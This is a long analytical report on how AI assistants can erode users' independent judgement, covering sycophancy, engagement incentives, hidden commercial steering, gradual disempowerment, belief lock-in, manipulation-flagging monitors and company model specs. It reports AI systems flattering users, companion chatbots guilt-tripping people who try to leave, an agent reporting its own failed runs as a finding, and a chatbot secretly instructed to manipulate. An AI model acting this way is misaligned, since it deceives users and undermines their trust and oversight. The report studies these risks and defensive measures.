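The best-known case is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised users extravagantly. People posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and supporting someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

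OpenAI said the problem arose after it added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. It concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The New York Times later reported that people who tried the update had also been more likely to return each day, so a company judging by daily visits would have considered it a success.

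OpenAI noticed this update because the flattery was obvious and the public complained. A model that became slightly more agreeable with each release might never draw such complaints, especially if users approved of each change.

### When a model disappears

OpenAI withdrew the flattering update but kept an earlier version of GPT-4o, which many people became fond of. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend or a partner. Others missed its writing style or had built their work around it. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share is still hundreds of thousands of people.

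Their distress resembles withdrawal, but people also grieve when a friend moves away or a favourite café closes. Nobody can say how many of these users were addicted without knowing whether they had tried to cut down or had neglected other parts of their lives. The protests do show that some people could not substitute one model for another, and that a model's owner has great power over people attached to it, since the owner can change or remove it at any time.

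### Apps that make it hard to leave

Some companion apps try to keep people from ending a conversation. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot responded with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted that it had more to tell. In experiments with American adults, such messages increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

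Leaving for good can be even harder. Shen and colleagues report that in 2025, Character.AI warned people who were about to delete their accounts that they would lose their chats, memories and "the love that we shared". Ordinary assistants don't usually plead with people to stay, but many end an answer by offering to do something else. These offers are often useful, but they also invite another message.

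Memory makes an assistant harder to leave for a more practical reason, because a new one knows nothing about the user. It may do little to make people more attached. Kirk and colleagues found that memory had little effect on most of their measures, even though people could easily tell whether the model remembered them. (The warm versions also gave people the impression that the AI knew them, even when it had no memory.) A month may be too short to show whether memory increases attachment, since the model had only 20 short conversations to remember. The evidence so far suggests that people stay with an assistant that remembers them mainly because its memory is useful.

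### Do owners gain from longer conversations?

A company that sells advertising can show more ads when people talk for longer. A company that charges a fixed subscription gets the same fee either way, and each extra message costs it money to produce. Suppose a subscriber sends 50 messages a day, or 1,500 a month. For each one, the model rereads 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation and writes 300 more. At $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, which OpenAI charged for one of its cheaper models in October 2026, a message costs

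5,000 × $0.000001 + 300 × $0.000005 = $0.0065.

That comes to $9.75 a month, or about half of a $20 subscription. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges, but a company selling fixed-price subscriptions still has no reason to want idle conversation. A company selling ads does, if the ads bring in more than $6.50 per thousand messages.

Subscriptions give an assistant's owner a reason to want users to become attached, because the owner earns more when fewer people cancel. If 5 per cent of subscribers leave each month, the average one stays for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months and, at $20 a month, pays $400 in total. If fewer people cancel because they would be sad to lose the assistant, and the rate falls to 4 per cent, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500. The owner then earns a quarter more from each subscriber, even if nobody spends more time talking to the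 assistant. Companion apps can charge for the relationship more directly. Many charge $10 to $20 a month for extra features, and Scientific American reports that Replika users have to pay before their chatbot can be a partner or spouse.

Most companies that run large assistants have several sources of income. OpenAI sells ads and subscriptions, and charges other companies to use its models. Business customers are probably the best protection against the pursuit of engagement for its own sake, because employers want their staff to finish their work rather than keep chatting. But a company could train a warmer assistant for consumers than the one it sells to employers.

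Lawsuits and bad publicity can outweigh the gains from keeping people talking. Character.AI announced a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, and an end to their open-ended conversations, after it was sued by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). Those users were presumably among its most devoted. Such pressure works best when the harm is visible and severe. It does much less for someone who spends an hour each evening on conversations she no longer enjoys.

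OpenAI said in August 2025 that it judges ChatGPT by whether people leave having done what they came to do, not by how long they spend using it. It also said it looks at whether they come back, as a sign that the product is useful. People often do return to a tool because it works, but the people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues who wanted the AI more while liking it less would return too. A count of returning users would not distinguish them from people the assistant had helped.

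## What would near-human AI add to the problem?

Many of the experiments described so far used models now more than a year old. Newer models are closer to near-human AI, which does most mental work about as well as a capable person but is better at some tasks than others.

### How close is AI now?

In December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are weaker at work that calls for judgement. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and marks the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the previous round, Anthropic's Claude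 Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests for AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic checks help developers train models in mathematics and code, but such checks are much harder to devise when nobody can say exactly what counts as success.

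### Mistakes that users can't see

People check an assistant's answer by comparing it with what they already know, by following its reasoning, or by waiting to see whether the advice works. The first two get harder as the assistant becomes more capable than they are. In Epoch's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up, but most people would probably have believed the finding. Mollick (2026) observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' shortcomings are no longer simple errors or invented facts, and so are harder to describe.

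Suppose Ruth replaces her AI assistant with one that makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder for her to spot. In both cases, the company that owns the assistant slants 2 per cent of its answers.

| Share of all answers | Weaker assistant | Stronger assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | 5% | 1% |
| Slanted answers | 2% | 2% |
| *Share of these errors that Ruth spots* | *50%* | *5%* |
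| Honest mistakes she accepts | 2.5% | 0.95% |
| Slanted answers she accepts | 1% | 1.9% |
| Errors she notices | 3.5% (1 in 29 answers) | 0.15% (1 in 667 answers) |

Ruth accepts fewer wrong answers overall from the stronger assistant, so she has good reason to switch. But she accepts almost twice as many slanted ones, and she notices errors so rarely that she has little reason to suspect anything.

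She could ask a second AI to check the first. This should work well for a calculation, but less well for a moral or political argument if models are still poor judges of arguments. Even professional testers have difficulty evaluating models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

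### Choices made out of sight

AI agents can already do many errands on a computer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms, organise a calendar, research a subject and draft summaries in a user's email. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task.

When Ruth looks for a washing machine on a search page, she sees many machines besides the one she buys. A chat assistant shows her a shortlist, and she can ask what it left out. If an agent does the buying, she may see only the machine that arrives. Suppose 40 machines fit her budget, and the agent drops the ten whose sellers pay its owner no commission, without telling her. If every machine is equally likely to be the best buy, she misses the best one a quarter of the time, even though the agent has told her nothing false.

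In the experiment with sponsored books, the model had to persuade people to choose them. An agent with permission to buy doesn't have to persuade anyone, so the company that owns it can influence what people get without changing what they believe.

Agents can also negotiate with one another. If Ruth's agent and the shop's agent run on the same company's model, that company influences both sides of the bargain. It could also influence both sides of a private conversation. If Ruth and her sister have their agents write and summarise their messages, neither sister reads the other's own words. Still, an agent can compare 40 washing machines, which Ruth would never have the patience to do, and an honest one might save her a lot of money.

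### Independent sources lose their income

Reporters and experts discover the new facts that assistants depend on, and they give users a way to check assistants' answers. But assistants can take away the income that pays for this work. Suppose a local newspaper earns £1 million a year and spends £900,000. If a fifth of its readers start getting their news from assistants and its income falls by the same share, it earns £800,000 and can't cover its costs, because sending a reporter to council meetings costs the same however many people read the article. If the newspaper closes, the readers who stayed lose it too. It could try to stay open by licensing its articles to an AI company, but it would then depend on a company it ought to be investigating.

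Experts could lose work in a similar way. Hong, Burnham and Bye expect people to hand over each task once AI does it well enough to need no correction, as Epoch has partly done with charts. If clients stop paying solicitors to draft routine contracts, fewer young solicitors will learn to draft them, and eventually fewer people will be able to recognise a bad contract written by an AI. Teachers have more protection because they also look after children, but a government short of money might still employ fewer of them and give pupils AI tutors. So far these are mostly forecasts, though the Danish health site's loss of visitors may be an early sign.

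### Owners keep the best models

The leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a better model helps. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

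An owner with a similar advantage could try many versions of a slanted answer and keep the ones whose slant its best model had trouble detecting. Outside auditors would have to look for the slant with weaker models. The gap might also widen, because the companies use their models to build the next ones. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

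But speeding up a program is very different from changing people's minds. In the persuasion experiments, a small model trained to persuade did at least as well as a leading commercial one, so a secret model might give its owner less of an advantage in persuasion than in research.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

These changes could deprive people of influence even if no owner abused its position. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep institutions serving human interests in two ways. They do it deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers, and newspapers need reporters and readers. A minister who wants schools to teach a lie needs thousands of teachers to cooperate.

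If AI does this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. People may also have less deliberate control over institutions, since someone without wages has little to spend and a voter who relies on an assistant may be easier to mislead. AI would also make institutions better at pursuing goals that already harm people, such as keeping them scrolling. Kulveit and colleagues expect these effects to reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects the economy and the state.

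Their account of culture is closest to the worry about belief. Until now, an idea or custom has survived only if people remembered it and passed it on. False ideas and cruel customs could still survive, but a custom that ruined everyone who followed it would eventually run out of followers. AI can now write an article, choose who sees it and summarise it for them, and another model may learn from the summary. Ideas could therefore spread because they score well on the measures companies use to train AI, whether or not they benefit people.

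*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and claims that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. This claim is too confident, since reviews of the research on online echo chambers are inconclusive.

Ownership matters because owners decide what these systems are trained to do. An owner that makes its money from advertising may train them to hold people's attention, and one with political aims may train them to favour ideas it likes. Owners might also receive much of the money that now pays reporters and other workers, and they could spend it on political campaigns.

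But the argument also works if AI has no powerful owners. Suppose every model were free and every publisher honest. A magazine that used AI to write its articles could still charge less than one that paid writers, and the other magazine would have to use AI too or close. Breaking up the large AI companies would not stop this, and stronger competition might speed it up. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A reporter who prefers to write her own articles could lose work to a colleague who lets AI draft them, long before AI could replace either of them.

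The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who aren't needed will have no power. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments treat them well, partly because they vote. So voting can protect people the economy doesn't need, although retired people also have working relatives who care what happens to them. But in countries that live on oil, governments depend less on taxing citizens, and some political scientists think this is why many of them give citizens little say, though others dispute it.

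It is also hard to show that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that people would have to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case that people would lose their influence than that they would have no way to regain it.

### When models learn from people who learned from models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes another way people's beliefs could become hard to change. Models learn from what people write, people pick up beliefs from models, and later models learn those beliefs from people. The paper suggests that this loop can lead to lock-in, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and lasting while the alternatives fade.

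They illustrate this with a mathematical model in which one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown number, such as how well a drug works. Everyone repeatedly makes their own slightly inaccurate observations. The AI combines people's estimates and announces the result, and people combine the announcement with their own evidence. They don't realise that the announcement already includes their earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their new estimates and counts the same evidence again.

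What happens next depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating someone else's estimate as being as trustworthy as one's own. Each time confidence passes from the people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is less than 1, the recycled confidence fades and the group finds the truth. If it is more than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh what people learn later. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and about 1.5 per cent of the original confidence remains after 20 rounds. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the original confidence grows 45-fold over the same 20 rounds.

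Even a billion users wouldn't necessarily push the product above 1, because the AI would probably give each person less weight as the number of people grew. If it averages everyone's views, λ₁ is 1 ÷ (*N* − 1), so the product equals λ₂, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. We also can't tell from this result how wrong the group will be. If the errors in 100 people's first observations are independent, their average is typically about a tenth as far from the truth as one person's observation. The group would go badly wrong only if people shared an error from the start or the AI introduced one. An owner's slant is an error of this kind, and once users believed it, the owner's next model would learn it from them as if they had come up with it themselves.

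Qiu and colleagues also simulated lock-in with 100 copies of a small language model playing people. Each copy had an opinion on a subject from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that based its opinion on theirs. On all four subjects, the copies' opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation shows that lock-in can happen but not that it is likely.

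The evidence from real users is mixed. It comes from 837,989 conversations over a year on a website offering ChatGPT's models. The researchers measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in people's messages. If the feedback loop is real, variety should start to fall faster, or grow more slowly, when a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes the researchers could study. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, variety was lower after updates in all six variants of the analysis, but the result was statistically significant in only two.

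Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, because something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a new version might attract different uses. People who ask about fewer moral subjects also haven't necessarily changed their views. Companies could run a better test by randomly giving some users a model that had not learned from recent conversations, then comparing their opinions with other users' a year later.

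### Would rival systems prevent this?

One objection is that an owner couldn't steer people for long, because its rivals would have similar models and a reason to expose it. Ruth could have one company's agent check what another company's agent had rejected. The leading companies' models have similar capabilities, at least among those they have released. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that combines many tests, just behind another Anthropic model and one from OpenAI. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier.

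Competition is a good answer to the worry that owners will steer their models, but a poor answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that competition forces publishers and employers to replace people. It also does little about mistakes that all the models share. The objection would be stronger if competitors regularly uncovered hidden slants and users left as a result, and weaker if the leading models' errors became more alike or one company's unreleased models became far more capable than everyone else's.

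### Slow adoption and resistance

Another objection is that institutions will keep needing people for some time. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that all the AI work in their tests would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it, and they suggest this is why AI's effect on the economy lags behind its test scores. As long as somebody has to correct the output, employers need people who can recognise good work. But an employer may need a person until AI masters the last part of her job, and then not at all. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence that adoption will stay slow. Ordinary people have also taken up AI assistants very quickly, and their beliefs can change before employers adopt AI.

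Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would also resist. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would slide towards disaster without real opposition. In his view, people would interpret the changes in different ways and organise for and against them, and countries would adopt AI at different speeds. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, he argues that an invention makes a change possible, but people decide whether to make it.

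Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance requires the influence they expect people to lose. This is a good reply about a late stage of the process, but today people can still strike, vote and boycott. Jedlička does think, however, that the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the AI arrives.

This objection would be stronger if schools, unions or voters set limits on AI that lasted even when competitors elsewhere faced no such limits. It would be weaker if employers dropped their human reviewers as soon as a model met the standard and few people protested.

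### Could a loyal adviser make people freer?

The most hopeful objection is that people can rely on something more capable without losing control. A rich man depends on his lawyer, accountant and doctor, yet he usually gets his way more often than someone who can't afford them. Near-human AI could give Ruth similar help. It could explain the terms of a loan, draft an appeal when an insurer refuses her claim, and warn her when a shop's agent is pressuring her. Before an election, it could give her the best case for each side and answer her questions. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests as a possible remedy. Such delegates might keep people influential even in an economy that no longer needed their work.

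Some of the benefit would cancel out. If Ruth and her landlord both have an excellent lawyer, neither gains an advantage, but Ruth is still much better off than if only the landlord had one.

The harder problem is the adviser's loyalty. The rich man chose his lawyer, pays her himself and can sue her if she betrays him. Ruth's adviser comes from a company that also has to please its shareholders, and perhaps advertisers. As the adviser becomes more capable, Ruth gains more if it is loyal, but finds it harder to tell whether it is. Even a loyal adviser could end up choosing her aims if she asked it what to want as often as how to get it.

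A long trial could test this objection. Researchers could give a random group of people a capable adviser for a year or two, then see whether they won more disputes than others, understood what they had signed, and could defend their decisions without its help. If they also overruled the adviser when it misjudged what they wanted, that would be especially good evidence for the objection. The objection would look much weaker if their choices drifted towards whatever made money for the adviser's owner, or if they managed worse after losing the adviser than they had before the trial.

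## What can developers and users do to protect independent judgement?

People who rely on AI assistants face four problems: hidden steering by the assistant's owner, accepting answers too readily, being unable to stop using the assistant, and losing skills they still need. Few measures help with more than one or two of these. Links to sources, for example, help people check an answer, but they don't help someone who stays up until three every night talking to a chatbot.

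### Exposing hidden steering

Warnings had little effect in the experiments with sponsored books and biased writing aids, perhaps because people couldn't tell where they were being influenced. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried pointing out the influence during a conversation with a chatbot. In their October 2026 experiment, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful belief, using tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority.

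About half of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve.

People without the flags moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100, while those with the flags moved 3.3. The flags also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7. They had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice.

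The researchers tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so it's unclear which of them worked. They also used the eight beliefs that had shifted most in an earlier experiment, which probably made the effect larger. Because every chatbot in the study was manipulative, the results don't show whether flags would make people distrust honest advice too.

Most people who saw the flags didn't confront the chatbot. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages, and in about 40 per cent they offered no resistance. Smith and colleagues worry that flags could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system when they would do better to leave. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether flags help people leave.

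### Who would run the monitor?

The flags worked because the chatbot wrote a hidden plan before each reply, naming its tactic and aim, and the interface showed this information to the user. An owner that wanted to steer people would be unlikely to reveal such a plan, and a slant from post-training might not involve a plan at all.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other. A language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance.

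Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if steering were rare. Suppose an owner slants 20 of every 1,000 answers, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of honest answers. It flags 16 slanted answers and 0.05 × 980 = 49 honest ones. About three out of four flags are then false, and Ruth would probably learn to ignore them.

The owner of a model can usefully monitor the businesses that rent it because it can read their instructions, such as a travel agency's instruction to push an expensive flight. To protect users from the owner, someone else has to run the monitor, such as a browser company, a consumer group, or Ruth, using an open-weight model on her own computer. But they would have to use the text-only method, which is the one that failed, because they would see only the finished text.

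An outside monitor might do better by putting Ruth's question to several other assistants and showing her what hers left out. This could reveal that a shortlist of washing machines omits a good cheap one, even if nothing in the answer's wording is manipulative. But if the monitor sends her questions to other companies, they learn about her too. An independent auditor who could see the owner's instructions, advertising systems and records of the model's reasoning would have better evidence, but the owner would have to allow this or the law require it.

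### Making people less ready to defer

An assistant can make its answers easier to question by citing sources and showing where those sources disagree. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. So a link may protect Ruth better than more explanation. But the assistant's owner still chooses which sources she sees, and many people never open them.

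An assistant can also ask for the user's view before giving its own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People in these three groups followed wrong recommendations less often than people who were given a recommendation with an explanation. However, people gave the most protective designs the lowest ratings, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy thinking hard.

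People may also prefer an assistant that gives them worse advice about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a flattering AI made people surer they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An assistant that asks a user how her sister sees their quarrel might help her more and still get a lower rating.

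When a question depends on values, an assistant can explain what the user would give up with each choice and leave the decision to them. This seems sensible for most family quarrels, though there is little evidence about whether people still endorse the judgements they reach this way a year later. But if a user says her partner hit her, asking her to weigh her priorities would be a poor response, because she needs to hear plainly that this is abuse.

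### Rewarding advice that turns out well

If people like flattering answers today but regret them later, developers could train models on the later judgement. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. They used a language model to simulate what happened after a purchase, such as whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, and only then rated the advice. People using the resulting assistant reached their goals more often and were more satisfied than people using one trained on immediate ratings.

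But a simulated purchase is much simpler than a year of conversations about someone's marriage. To learn about slow harms such as dependence, a developer would have to ask real people weeks or months later. Many would not reply, and the company might have replaced the model by then. Later ratings also can't correct mistakes that people never discover, such as paying too much for a washing machine that works well.

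Developers can also reduce attachment by making the tool less like a person. In the month-long trial of warm and cold versions of a model, people found the cold ones about as helpful but were less sad when conversations ended. For some tasks, an assistant needn't converse at all. It could show Ruth a table of washing machines that she can sort by price or running cost, so she would have no reason to talk to it for longer than she needed. But a table can't respond to her particular doubts, whereas AIs have talked some people out of conspiracy theories by responding to theirs.

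### Help that keeps people practising

The clearest evidence that design can protect a skill comes from mathematics lessons. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that used teachers' notes to give hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI.

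The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI, these students scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than the group without AI.

A school can choose the version that gives hints, but a student at home can open another assistant and ask for the answer. Adults often have good reason to ask for the answer too. For example, someone who needs a letter in French by noon may not want to learn the language.

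### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the version of 29 October 2026 is built around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and shouldn't guess which side the user wants to hear.

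According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's Model Spec covers cases where a user wants to learn a skill but asks the model to do the work. The model should briefly explain the trade-off, without giving an unwanted lecture, and let the user choose between handing over the task and doing it together. It should also encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and shouldn't become a substitute for the user's relationships.

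In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse later asks it for a lava cake. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether she means this as an exception or would like to wait before deciding. Placing the order without asking would ignore her earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much weight.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the difficulty behind this example. OpenAI doesn't want its models to aim for immediate approval, but it also doesn't want them to decide privately what someone "really" wants. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases. It would be more useful to know what ChatGPT should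 do if Ruth asked for a verdict on her sister every night for a month.

Many of the rules are also only defaults. OpenAI gives each rule a level that determines who can override it, and tries to put as many as possible at the lowest level, where context alone can override them. This avoids treating adults like children, but a default offers little protection to someone who keeps asking for flattery.

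### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and avoid encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but it is different if she has said she wants to improve. The document also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and should not influence people in ways it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

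Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI's does. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that Claude's constitution lists values such as autonomy and wellbeing but largely leaves Claude to weigh them. Anthropic may also give Claude further guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. Anthropic says these should never conflict with the constitution, but outsiders who haven't seen them can't tell which of Claude's answers they affect.

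In July 2026 Anthropic also introduced Reflect, a tool that shows people how they use Claude. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026), users can see their main topics, when they use Claude and the kinds of task they give it over the past one, three, six or 12 months. They can also set quiet hours and reminders to take a break. At launch the tool didn't show how much time people had spent with Claude, but UTHSC's *AI Pro Tip*, a university notice that repeats Anthropic's announcement, said it would later.

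Anthropic creates the recap only if the user opens its page, so people who avoid thinking about their habit may never see one. The recap also never gives counts or percentages for distressing topics. This is considerate, but someone who discusses her loneliness with Claude every night won't learn from the recap how often she does it.

### Can outsiders check, and what if it costs money?

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with the spec. Outsiders can test whether the models follow some of the rules. A tester could tell ChatGPT that she is learning Spanish, ask it to translate a letter, and see whether it offers to work on the translation with her. A single conversation proves little, so she would have to repeat the test with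 different histories and wordings and count how often it makes the offer.

*SpecEval* (2025) automated this kind of test by turning companies' published rules into questions for their models and having other models judge the answers. It found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The paper also points to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which broke OpenAI's rule against sycophancy.

Tests like these can show whether an assistant flatters a stranger, but researchers need to follow real users to learn whether it leaves them better able to think after a year. Anthropic has run a pilot in which Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. This is much better evidence than a company's own claims, but Anthropic paid for the analysis, its legal and privacy teams reviewed the set-up, and each sample covered only a short period. To test Reflect,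 Anthropic could offer it to a random half of its users and let outside researchers compare how the two groups used Claude six months later.

Developers' promises to protect independent judgement are harder to keep when they cost money. Suppose an assistant has 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and a comparison of two versions shows that 2 per cent would leave if it kept asking for their opinion before giving its own. The developer would lose $240 million a year (1 million × $20 × 12). It could remove the feature and still claim to support human agency, because nobody outside the company would know the results. Its commitment would be more convincing if it published such comparisons, including those in which the safer version lost users.

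The companies' other aims may help or hinder efforts to protect independent judgement. One of OpenAI's stated goals for the Model Spec is to keep its "license to operate", which gives it a reason to avoid scandals. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, but only after public complaints. Reflect can remind people to stop using Claude, but it can also suggest new ways to use it, as Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026) reports. These suggestions may be useful, but they also serve Anthropic's interest in having people use Claude more.

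### What people can do themselves

People don't have to wait for better assistants, but some popular advice has much more evidence behind it than the rest.

| Habit | Main problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before asking | Deference | Experiments support it, at least for simple decisions |
| Finding out later whether the answer was right | Deference | Experiments support it |
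| Asking for hints instead of answers | Loss of skill | Good evidence for mathematics students |
| Consulting a rival model | Hidden steering | Indirect; models share many errors |
| Practising regularly without AI | Loss of skill | Sensible guess; little direct testing |
| Limiting hours | Dependence | Sensible guess; the reason for use may matter more |

Forming a view before asking an assistant takes little effort. Ruth could write one sentence about what she thinks is behind the rail strike before she asks. If the assistant disagrees, she will notice and can look for the reason. Finding out afterwards who was right also helps, as it did in the experiments with an unreliable adviser, but many of her questions about her family will never have a clear answer.

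A second assistant is most useful when the company behind the first has a stake in the answer. If Ruth asks two companies' assistants for the best washing machine and only one leaves out a cheap brand, she can ask about that brand next. If they agree on what is causing her numb fingers, they may still be making the same mistake, so she should ask a doctor about a serious symptom.

A limit on hours is easy to set, but it counts an hour of translation the same as an hour of seeking comfort. In the study that questioned people again after a year, using AI to cope with difficulties was more closely linked to problems than frequent use was. Ruth might therefore do better with a rule about what she uses the assistant for, such as calling a friend before she discusses her sister with it, though nobody seems to have tested such a rule.

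Schools can do more than individuals because they control the setting. They can give pupils assistants that offer hints, and hold supervised tests often enough to notice when homework improves but learning doesn't. They can also keep study time fixed, since the undergraduates who learned more with AI had to study for a set amount of time. A ban on AI at home would be much harder to enforce, and would also stop pupils from using it well.

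Workplaces can protect skills by measuring them. The hospital that introduced AI for radiation planning, for example, could have asked each specialist to make one plan in 20 by hand and recorded the time and quality. If AI cuts planning time by 15 per cent, and a plan made by hand takes as long as it did before, the average time falls to

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 1 = 85.75 per cent

of the old figure. The hospital would keep 14.25 of the 15 percentage points it had gained, and would find out whether its staff could still work if the system failed.

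## What can law and public institutions do?

Legal duties are harder for a company to drop than voluntary safeguards, which it can abandon once they drive away too many subscribers. By December 2026 the European Union had several laws that limit how AI may influence people, and some American states had laws on companion chatbots. Legislators wrote few of these rules to address an owner's power over what people believe, so the rules cover some parts of that problem better than others.

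### The EU's ban on manipulation

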